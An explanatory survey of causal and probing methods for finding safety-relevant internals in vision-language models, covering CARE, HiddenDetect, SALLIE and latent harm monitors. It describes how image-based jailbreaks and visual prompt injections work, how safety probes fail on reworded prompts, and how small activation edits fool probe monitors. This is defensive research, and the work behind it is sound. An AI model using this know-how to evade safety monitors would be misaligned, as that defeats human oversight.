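# Causal methods for locating unsafe channels in vision-language models, and how they differ from probing

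## Channels, probes, interventions and causal discovery

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training does not prevent every failure. Some attackers put a forbidden instruction inside a picture instead of the text prompt. Others alter the pixels slightly until the model complies. VLMs can also fail without an attacker. They often miss cases where an image and a question are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a photograph of a street with a red traffic light and a question about crossing it.

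Repairing these failures requires knowing which internal part was responsible. One way to look for it is to record the model's internal states and check which of them correlate with unsafe answers. Causal methods go further by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes too. Two papers from 2026 do this for VLM safety at length. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou et al., 2026) presents CARE, a framework that switches off layers and modules to find "unsafe channels" and then edits the activity there. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi et al., 2026) studies hazards of the traffic-light kind. It introduces SSU-Bench, a set of nearly identical safe and unsafe inputs, and copies internal states from the model's run on one input into its run on the counterpart.

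### From image and request to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes this design for the open LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL families. The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and the projector maps those vectors to the width that the language model uses. A tokenizer splits the text request into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets its own vector. The projected image vectors, called visual tokens, join the text vectors in one sequence, and the language model predicts text from it.

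According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's model cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges every four neighbouring squares into one visual token. An image of 840 by 560 pixels gives 2,400 squares and 600 visual tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each token is a list of 3,584 numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 instead turns every image into 256 visual tokens.

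Inside the language model, each position in the row keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector and leaves the old content in the sum, a point that *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) makes the basis of its analysis. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, with r(l) for the vector after layer l:

r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

The term a(l) comes from the attention module (MHSA), which moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads computes its own weights for how much to take from each position. The term f(l) comes from the feed-forward module (FFN), which transforms each position on its own. Zhu and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that attention mostly routes information, while an FFN behaves like a memory that detects a pattern and writes features that influence the next word. After the last layer, the model turns the vector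 at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, and repeats the process.

Every module only adds to the vector, so the final vector is exactly the starting vector plus all the modules' additions. These additions don't independently measure each module's responsibility for the result, because later modules compute theirs from what earlier ones wrote. Removing one addition therefore changes many others.

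The order of the input also matters because, in most of these language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the request, the visual tokens contain no information about the request, and the model can combine the two only at the text positions that follow. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer design, DeepStack, that feeds image features into several layers of the language model. In such a model, overwriting the visual tokens before the first layer does not replace everything the image contributes.

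### What can count as a channel

In this literature, a channel is any internal part of the model that could carry a signal towards the output. It may be a whole layer, a module, an attention head or a neuron (a single number in an internal vector). It may also be a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers. The usual way to find a direction, as *HARC* (2026) describes it, is to average the hidden states for one set of prompts, such as harmful ones, and subtract the average for a contrasting set. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. An input of 600 visual tokens and 40 text tokens has 640 positions, so a single pass through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces 17,920 layer states, and nobody tests every number in them individually.

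The phrase "unsafe channel" is also ambiguous in a way that matters more than grain. It may refer to a part that helps to write the harmful content, or to a part that carries the refusal, in which case harm appears when the part fails. Switching off (ablating) the first kind should lower the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial inputs that get an unsafe answer, while ablating the second should raise it. When Fu and colleagues blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose. They describe these layers as pathways for unsafe behaviour, but the rise is what one would expect if the layers carried refusal.

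Work on text-only language models gives good reason to keep these roles separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Adding either direction to the hidden states (steering) made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. They therefore appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "No" and "Certainly" as the allowed answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

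One weakness of the test is that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer, as a reader commented on the blog version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. Zhao and colleagues agreed that "refusal" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction seems to bring out refusal words more than a considered decision to decline. The objection doesn't affect the separation between the two directions, but it does mean that the label "refusal" should be read more narrowly than it sounds.

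Producing harmful text seems separable from both. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much zeroing each weight would hinder those answers. They spared the weights that ordinary tasks depend on and zeroed the highest-ranked of the rest, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters (40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-parameter model). Harmful compliance under jailbreaks dropped sharply, but the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Zeroing random weights of matching size did not have the same effect. Orgad and colleagues call the weights necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

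For VLMs, a single safe-or-unsafe score mixes these roles together. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore scores each answer separately on whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. A model that shows awareness may refuse or comply, and a model can also refuse "blindly", with no sign of why. Blind refusals can mislead ablation studies because a damaged model that refuses everything looks safe.

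### Three rungs of evidence

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who shaped the modern theory of causation, sorts causal questions into a three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate each rung.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a researcher may conclude | What does not follow |
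|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain internal states go together with refusals? | One can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the state change how often the model refuses? | Changing this state changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, which change of state would have caused a refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change works for other prompts |

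Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label such as "harmful" from hidden states, belong to the association rung. Joshi and colleagues put attribution there too. Attribution methods score how strongly each input token or internal part is associated with an output, and the scores are often shown as a heat map over the image. Ablation belongs to the intervention rung, and so does activation patching, which copies a hidden state from the model's run on one input into its run on another.

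Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support a claim on the next, but papers often make such claims. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The measure is rough because they had to assign verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, and some researchers use those verbs out of habit. A claim such as "layer 16 encodes safety" is still worth checking against what the researchers did to layer 16.

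### A channel that a probe can read and the output ignores

A toy network shows why the difference between association and intervention matters. Let Z be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is not. The network copies Z into two internal channels, A and B. The output depends only on A. The network refuses when A is 1 and complies when A is 0.

A probe trained on B predicts perfectly whether a request is harmful and whether the network will refuse it. Yet setting B to 0 on every run changes none of the network's answers, while setting A to 0 makes it comply with every harmful request. A probe on A would score exactly the same as the probe on B, because A and B never differ on an ordinary run. More data from ordinary runs would therefore not show which one causes the refusals.

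Something similar happens in real models. Joshi and colleagues describe how a linear probe could identify parts of speech with over 97% accuracy from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. When other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

Suppose a researcher does not know how the toy network's output depends on A and B, and considers four possible wirings. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the network refuses.

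| The network refuses when | Accuracy of a probe on B | Refusals with A set to 0 | Refusals with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B is 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| both are 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| at least one is 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe's results fit all four wirings equally well, so causal inference calls the wirings an equivalence class. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence and the stated assumptions narrow the possible explanations to one or only to such a class. Setting B to 0 narrows the class but does not identify a single wiring. If nothing changes, the network may not use B, or may use it only as a backup when A fails. Setting A to 0 in a separate test distinguishes these two cases. The claim that B plays no role because ablating it changed nothing therefore needs more support than it usually gets.

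### Total and indirect effects

Ablation shows what happens when a part of the model is removed. But when changing an input changes the answer, researchers often want to know how much of that effect passed through a particular part, called a mediator.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures a "refusal signal", the value of the hidden state along a refusal direction, with and without a blank image next to the request. It takes this measurement at the last input token, before the model has produced any of its answer. In three of five VLMs, the signal moved in the same direction as the refusals. Adding the image is an intervention on the input, so the image caused both shifts. But it could have caused each one separately, as with A and B in the toy network. Testing whether the signal passes the image's effect on to the refusals requires changing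 the signal while keeping the input fixed.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, gave this idea its formal shape. His example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Write x for the baseline condition (no drug) and x′ for the changed one (drug), Y for the outcome, M for the mediator (aspirin), and M(x′) for the amount of aspirin a patient takes when on the drug. E stands for the average over patients. Then:

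Total effect = E[Y(x′) − Y(x)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))]

The indirect effect is the change in outcome when each patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that he or she would have taken on it. This change is due to the aspirin alone. The outcome Y(x, M(x′)) combines the untreated condition with the aspirin dose from the treated one. A doctor can learn that dose only by giving the drug, and then the patient no longer counts as untreated. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) calls such quantities "cross-world" and notes that real-world experiments cannot observe them.

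A neural network has no such difficulty, because a researcher can run it twice. Activation patching follows the formula term by term:

1. Run the model on x′ and save the state of the chosen part. This is M(x′).
2. Run the model on x and record the output. This is Y(x, M(x)), which is just Y(x).
3. Run the model on x again, overwrite the part with the saved state, let all later layers recompute, and record the output. This is Y(x, M(x′)).

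The difference between the last two outputs is the indirect effect for that pair of inputs, and the average over many pairs estimates the natural indirect effect. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues report a closely related number, normalised recovery. For a single pair, this is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which is the full difference between the outputs for the two inputs. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to its value for the other input.

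In the toy network, let x be a harmless request, x′ a harmful one, and let Y be 1 for a refusal. The total effect is 1. Patching A gives an indirect effect of 1 and patching B gives 0, both of which are correct. But if the network refuses only when both channels are 1, patching either one alone gives 0, and if one channel is enough, patching either gives 1. The indirect effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, while the total effect is 1 in both, so they can't be treated as shares of the total. The same is true with a single mediator M. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the direct effect (the part that bypasses M) and the indirect effect with the input held at baseline do not in general add up to the total effect.

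Ablation fits the formula less well because it sets M to a value the researcher chooses, often zero, which may not occur under either x or x′. It therefore measures the effect of removing the part, which can differ from the effect the part normally transmits.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then kept the original sentence but set individual neurons to the values they take in the "man" sentence. In a related test with pronouns, they did the same with attention heads. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing just 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them.

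Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues used it to look for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran a prompt about the Space Needle, ran it again with random noise added to the name, and then restored one clean hidden state at a time to see whether this brought back the answer "Seattle". The noisy prompt is x here, and the clean one is x′. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points. The result became famous, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported.

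Whether patching reaches the counterfactual rung of Pearl's ladder is disputed. Vig and colleagues stress that a researcher can observe the same network under both conditions, which is impossible with a patient and suggests the counterfactual rung. Joshi and colleagues keep patching on the intervention rung, because a counterfactual claim in their sense needs a model of what stays fixed, and patching supplies only the change. The dispute shrinks when the question is made exact. Researchers can find out whether a prompt would have led to a refusal with one particular vector swapped for another by rerunning the model, since nothing else can vary with fixed weights and no random sampling. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the knife in the picture, they must also show that the swapped vector represents recognising the knife and nothing else.

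### Two senses of "causal discovery"

In statistics, causal discovery means inferring an unknown causal graph from data. The researcher starts with measurements of several variables and uses an algorithm, often one that tests for conditional independence, to work out which variables influence which. The data often identify only an equivalence class, a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. For example, if X influences M and M influences Y, then X and Y are related, but the relation disappears once M is held constant. The same pattern appears if M influences both X and Y, so observations of the three variables cannot distinguish between the two graphs.

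Mediation analysis, by contrast, starts with a known causal graph. Vig and colleagues treat the network itself as the graph, running from input to output. The architecture fixes the arrows, so researchers do not have to infer them. They intervene to measure how much each path matters for a given behaviour.

The title of the CARE paper, by Fu and colleagues, includes "causal discovery", but the paper describes mediation analysis and the blocking of layers and modules in a network whose connections are already known. This is causal discovery only in the loose sense of any causal search for responsible parts. LVLM-Interpret is one of the few examples in VLM research of causal discovery in the strict sense, because it infers a graph over image and text tokens.

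Knowing the wiring also does not guarantee a single answer. Joshi and colleagues warn that a successful patch shows that one set of parts is enough to shift the behaviour, but another set might have worked just as well. It took two separate ablations to tell apart four toy wirings that differed in only two channels, whereas a VLM has thousands of layer states on every run.

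## Reading safety from hidden states with probes

Intervening on a VLM is slow because every state under test needs at least one extra run. Probing is faster because it needs only recorded states, and one ordinary run produces all of them. In the toy network, a probe could predict refusals perfectly from a channel that had no effect on the output. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to block dangerous requests. If a probe can detect the danger from hidden states before the model writes anything, the block works whether or not those states affect the output.

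### Training a probe and checking it

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, often the one at the last token of the input, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, record h for each, and adjust w and b, without changing the model, until p is as close as possible to the labels.

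The usual score for a probe is its AUROC (or AUC), the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, a detector with a high AUROC can still fail in use if its threshold is wrong.

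A hidden state in Qwen2.5-VL-7B holds 3,584 numbers. A probe with that many weights can fit a few hundred training prompts perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its score on new prompts is informative. Those prompts must not repeat requests from the training set. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a test set whose 1,000 rows held only 700 different requests. A random split puts copies of the same request in both training and testing, so they kept all copies of a request together in one or the other.

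Control tasks test other explanations for a probe's good score. Li and colleagues require the AUROC to fall to within 0.05 of chance when the probe is retrained on shuffled labels. They also require the probe to beat, by at least 10 points, a classifier that sees only the input embeddings (the token vectors before any layer has processed them). Without that margin, the model's own computation may have added nothing. Running the same probe on a network with random weights addresses a similar concern.

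### What probes can do

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports some of the best results, with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety benchmarks for probes on the final-layer states of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that were harmful. The probes have 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the model's size. But a linear probe on one of those states would need only 4,097, and a bigger classifier can work out more of the task by itself.

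Detectors can also use hidden states to catch attacks that arrive through images. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) builds such a detector on small open VLMs. For each input, it takes the last token's state at several layers, finds the labelled training examples with the most similar states at each layer, and averages the share of malicious examples across the layers. Using Phi-3.5-vision, it caught all 646 visual attacks in the test and flagged 11% of the harmless visual inputs.

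Probes also require little extra computation, because they read states that the model computes anyway, and they finish before the answer begins. Li and colleagues found that a single pass over the prompt took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate an answer and have a separate judge model read it.

### A refusal vector for vision-language models

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, a paper at the ACL conference, read safety from a VLM without fitting any weights. Their method relies on the unembedding matrix, which the model uses after its last layer to score the vocabulary. They apply the same matrix to the states of earlier layers and look at how highly refusal words score there. The procedure has four steps:

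1. Collect the model's answers to harmful image-and-text prompts and list the common refusal words. Add any refusal-related words that appear among a layer's five highest-scoring tokens, and repeat until few new ones turn up. The published list has 20 entries, among them "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately".
2. Build the refusal vector r, which has one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for the listed tokens and 0 for all others.
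3. For a new input, convert the last position's state at layer l into vocabulary scores h(l), and compute the cosine similarity F(l) = h(l) · r / (|h(l)| |r|).
4. Plot F(l) over a chosen range of layers, take the area under the curve, and flag the input if the area exceeds a threshold.

Since r contains only ones and zeros, F(l) is the sum of the 20 listed tokens' scores, scaled by the overall size of the score vector. In the paper's illustration, the values at five layers are −0.001, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 for a malicious query, and −0.002, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006 for a benign one. The areas under the two curves are 0.0515 and 0.020, so a threshold between those values separates the two queries.

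To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues averaged F(l) over six unsafe prompts and over six safe ones, then subtracted the safe average from the unsafe average. They kept every layer from the first to the last at which this difference exceeds its value at the model's final layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, these are layers 16 to 29.

On LLaVA, the detector's AUROC was 0.868 on XSTest (text prompts, some of which only sound dangerous), 0.976 on FigStep's text attacks, 0.846 on FigStep's image attacks, and 0.997 on the image attacks in MM-SafetyBench. The average was 0.922, against 0.798 for the best competing method. On two other VLMs, the detector averaged 0.903 (CogVLM) and 0.826 (Qwen-VL).

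In a separate comparison on FigStep's images, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with all except the chosen layers. Leaving out a layer removes it only from the score and doesn't change how the VLM runs. The comparison therefore shows where refusal words are readable, but not whether those layers produce refusals.

One experiment in the paper did intervene on the model, by multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29. LLaVA rejected 33 harmless but alarming-sounding queries before the change, 47 with a factor of 1.1, and 49 with a factor of 1.2. This suggests that the layers affect refusal, but the published comparison scales only layers inside the chosen range, so it can't establish that they matter more than other layers.

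The word list also mixes refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with words such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", which could score highly because of the subject of a request. A high F(l) may therefore reflect recognition of a harmful topic, preparation for a refusal, or both. Zhao and colleagues distinguished between the two.

### Harmful and harmless sets that differ in other ways

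HiddenDetect's image tests took all their harmless items from MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual questions. FigStep's harmful items are pictures of written text, with a request to fill in the missing content. A detector that recognised pictures of text, or the wording of that request, would score well without detecting harm. One of the six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers also has FigStep's empty numbered list. Jiang and colleagues controlled for format better in the text version of FigStep, where half of their 300 harmless prompts copied the step-by-step format of the attacks. The AUROC stayed high.

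Azov and colleagues retested HiddenDetect on their own mix of data. It missed every FigStep image and 91% of the visual prompt injections (images with instructions that try to override the developer's). It raised no false alarms on harmless images, but only because it flagged so little. According to their main text, they chose the threshold to keep false alarms on validation data below 0.1%, which is very strict. The retest therefore doesn't refute the published AUROC, but it shows that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. With Gemma-3 as the underlying model, their own detector missed all 140 attacks from one source. Its harmless images also came from visual question-answering benchmarks, so its good results could partly reflect image style too.

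In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this confound more directly with text-only prompts. They trained probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy, then tested them on datasets not used in training. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Another probe, on Gemma-3-27B, detected none of the HarmBench requests. On the original data, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, usually scoring above 95%.

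Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request and keeping the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should classify the new version as harmless. On altered prompts from one benchmark, the Llama probe did so only 20.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers paraphrased the same prompts to remove the typical phrasing, which had been causing the probe to label them harmful.

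Accuracy at a fixed threshold exaggerates the collapse somewhat, because new data can shift all the scores without worsening the ranking. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, avoided this by using AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. They tested 15 models on text requests reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness finding, fell from near-perfect scores on familiar data to a median of 0.62. A classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 0.75. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class reached 0.81, about the same as a classifier on ordinary sentence embeddings (0.79).

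So better training data helps, and hidden states had one clear advantage. When a persuasive argument surrounded the harmful request, the probe beat the sentence-embedding classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, and did so in all 15 models. Topic is harder to control for. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Schwarz in which AUROC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts about the same subject.

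### Labels on the input and labels on the answer

Researchers also often cite probe results as evidence about whether a model will behave safely, although most safety probes are trained to predict whether the request is harmful. If a model recognises a harmful request and refuses it, such a probe gives a high score for harm even though the model's answer is safe.

Li and colleagues measured the difference between recognising a harmful request and recognising an unsafe answer. They used text prompts with four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B) in five scenarios, including jailbreak templates and requests in mixed languages. The clearest comparison comes from a scenario that varied whether a request looked like part of an evaluation, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from the instruction set Alpaca. Probes trained to recognise harmful requests did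 so with a mean AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers scored the same kind of probe against the safety of the model's answer, the mean fell to 0.83. Separate judge models, which could read the answer, reached 0.84.

Most of an AUROC of 0.83 could come from recognising harmful requests rather than predicting how the model will respond to them. The proportions in a follow-up by the same team illustrate this. Llama received 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and gave 49 unsafe answers. Suppose all 49 followed harmful requests, and a detector gives every harmful request a 1 and every harmless one a 0. Each of the 49 cases then scores higher than all 500 harmless requests and ties with the other 451 harmful ones. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (500 + 225.5) / 951, or 0.76, even though the detector has no information about which harmful requests will succeed.

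The follow-up addressed this by training new probes on the right label, a rating of each answer by several judge models. The probes learned to predict this rating from the last prompt token, before the model generated the answer. The researchers also kept copies of a request together and removed a flaw in the older data, where item numbers in the prompts had correlated with the labels.

| Model | Older probe: harmful request | Older probe: unsafe answer | New probe: unsafe answer | New probe: unsafe answer, harmful requests only |
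|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The older and newer columns use different answers and prompt formats, so their differences don't measure the benefit of the new labels exactly. The last column is the most informative because all its requests are harmful. Recognising harm therefore doesn't help, and the imaginary detector would score 0.5. Hidden states evidently contain information about the coming answer, which the older probes weren't trained to detect.

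Even correct labels can be predicted from shortcuts. In the scenario that changed the model's persona, Li and colleagues found that the length of Llama's response alone predicted the target with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. The choice of baseline matters just as much. In the evaluation scenario, probes beat a crude search for refusal phrases by an average of 0.385 but had no advantage over a good judge model.

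### A readable signal that gives little control

Probing a VLM also raises the question of whether the probe reads the combination of image and text or only one of them. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies "implicit toxicity", where harm arises from an image and a text that look harmless separately. The paper uses LlavaGuard, a VLM trained to judge safety, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM. Its probes are small neural networks that use the averaged states of layer 24 to classify inputs as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic.

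The LlavaGuard probe was 91.3% accurate on a random split. When the researchers held out whole groups of related examples, its accuracy fell to 33.4%, about what guessing among three equally common classes would give. The Qwen probe's accuracy held up, at 87.7% on the random split and 88.2% on the held-out groups. But removing the image barely changed its output. The average probability it gave the implicit class was 0.812 with the original image and text, and 0.824 without the image. A probe can therefore generalise well to new examples while relying only on the text.

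Park and colleagues tried to isolate the interaction by taking the state for the full input and subtracting the states for the image alone and the text alone:

r = h(both) − h(image) − h(text) + average benign state

On LlavaGuard, a probe on r reached 98.4% accuracy on held-out groups, and removing the image cut the probe's implicit-class probability from 0.862 to 0.017. On Qwen3.5, the same subtraction lowered held-out accuracy to 64.2%, and the implicit-class probability still barely depended on the image.

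They then edited the states using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features, out of 16,384 in this case. In LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of the features they had selected for this interaction lowered a classifier's probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. Clamping four to eight features also removed the signal and left benign inputs correctly classified. In Qwen3.5, small edits left the signal in place, and edits large enough to remove it also disturbed the benign inputs.

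These numbers are weaker causal evidence than they seem, because the classifier read the same features that the researchers edited. The effect on LlavaGuard's written answers is a better test, and it was small, even though the researchers could read the signal and erase it almost completely. For 200 pairs of safe images and safe texts that call for a careful answer, removing the selected directions during generation lowered the attack success rate from 95.5% to 92.0% (7 fewer unsafe answers) according to one judge model, and from 91.0% to 83.5% (15 fewer) according to another. The features could matter more than these results suggest, because the runtime edit was weaker than the deletion and later layers may have compensated for it.

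### When prediction is enough

Defenders of probes can reply that a monitor only has to predict, so the channel it reads doesn't have to be a cause. Sailors are right to watch a falling barometer even though it doesn't cause the storm. The toy network suggests that a channel outside the causal path may even be better to monitor. Suppose a jailbreak sets A to 0 and leaves B unchanged, so the network complies with a harmful request. A monitor on B would still catch the request, but one on A would miss it because A is the channel that failed.

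Mishra and colleagues tested whether language models contain a useful B. They compared Zhao and colleagues' two positions, the last instruction token and the final formatting token. At each position, they used prompts that one model refused and another answered, because a score that reflects only the prompt cannot match both models' decisions. Latent Guard's scores were nearly independent of the particular model's decision at the instruction token but followed it at the final formatting token.

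The researchers then let each monitor flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful reworded prompts, while Latent Guard caught 23% at the instruction token and 44% at the final token. The independent signal at the instruction token was therefore worse than watching for refusals, and the better signal at the final token mostly followed the model's own decision. Part of the gain was also an artefact of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 harmful requests that the search had marked as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

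The barometer argument therefore holds when the probe predicts the outcome the developer cares about, does so on inputs like those in actual use, and catches something a simpler method misses. Li and colleagues' newer probes meet the first condition and plausibly the third, since they predict which harmful requests will get unsafe answers. We don't know whether they work on requests from other sources, because the team's external test covered only the recognition of harmful inputs.

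A monitor's reliability also depends on whether anyone is trying to fool it. Li and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to the activations that their older probes read. These changes reversed the ranking in all ten model runs they attacked without changing the answers, although several of the scores had been no better than chance before the attack. The attack needs direct access to the activations, which someone typing prompts into a chatbot does not have.

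The argument does not justify using a probe to choose where to repair a model. A developer who edits a layer because a probe works there is assuming that the output depends on what the probe reads. Sometimes it does. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found one dominant direction among their weights. Steering along that direction or removing it reduced harmful answers with little loss of usefulness. The probes identified the direction, but the causal evidence came from intervening on it. In SSU-Bench, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compare probing with causal intervention directly by running a probe and activation patching on the same states.

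## CARE: locating layers and modules by switching them off

Before CARE edits any layer, its diagnosis stage uses ablation to test which layers the answers depend on. Fu and colleagues applied the diagnosis and the repair to two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. In their abstract, they describe the diagnosis as a causal mediation analysis that finds "neurons and layers that are causally responsible for unsafe behaviors". The experiments support a narrower claim, and their results are the opposite of what the name "unsafe channel" suggests.

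### Blocking whole layers

A blocked layer adds neither its attention term nor its feed-forward term, so the residual stream passes through it unchanged:

r(l) = r(l−1)

The later layers still run, but on a vector that lacks the blocked layer's contribution. Fu and colleagues blocked layers at different depths, gave the model harmful requests and measured the attack success rate. The rate peaked when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Both ranges are near the middle of the model.

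Comparing depths partly controls for the possibility that any damage makes the model comply. If it did, the compliance rate would rise by about the same amount wherever the block was. The rate instead peaks at certain depths, which shows that location matters.

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that location also mattered in a text-only model, Llama-3-8B. The model had been changed to save computation by skipping some of layers 17 to 32 for some tokens, which made it much less safe. Li and Harris restored one skipped layer at a time while the model read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 lowered the share of harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 didn't lower it at all. Each of these percentages matches a whole number of answers out of 32, so the sample may have been very small.

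### Feed-forward modules and attention

Fu and colleagues then tested the FFNs and attention separately within the key layers. In one test they bypassed the FFNs, so that each layer added only its attention term. In another they kept the FFNs but made the attention uniform, so that each head gave equal weight to every position it could attend to.

The supplement gives Qwen's results on the physical-harm category of MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that presents harmful requests in several forms. The table shows the attack success rate for each form.

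| Form of the request | No block | Attention made uniform | FFNs bypassed | Key layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 33% | 40% | 55% | 59% |
| Generated image with harmful text on it | 32% | 41% | 59% | 65% |
| Harmful text on a blank image | 39% | 40% | 56% | 58% |
| Text only | 31% | 34% | 51% | 53% |

The rate rises by an average of 5 points with uniform attention, 21.5 points with the FFNs bypassed and 25 points with the whole layers blocked. Bypassing the FFNs therefore produces most of the effect of blocking the layers. Fu and colleagues report the same pattern for LLaVA-OneVision.

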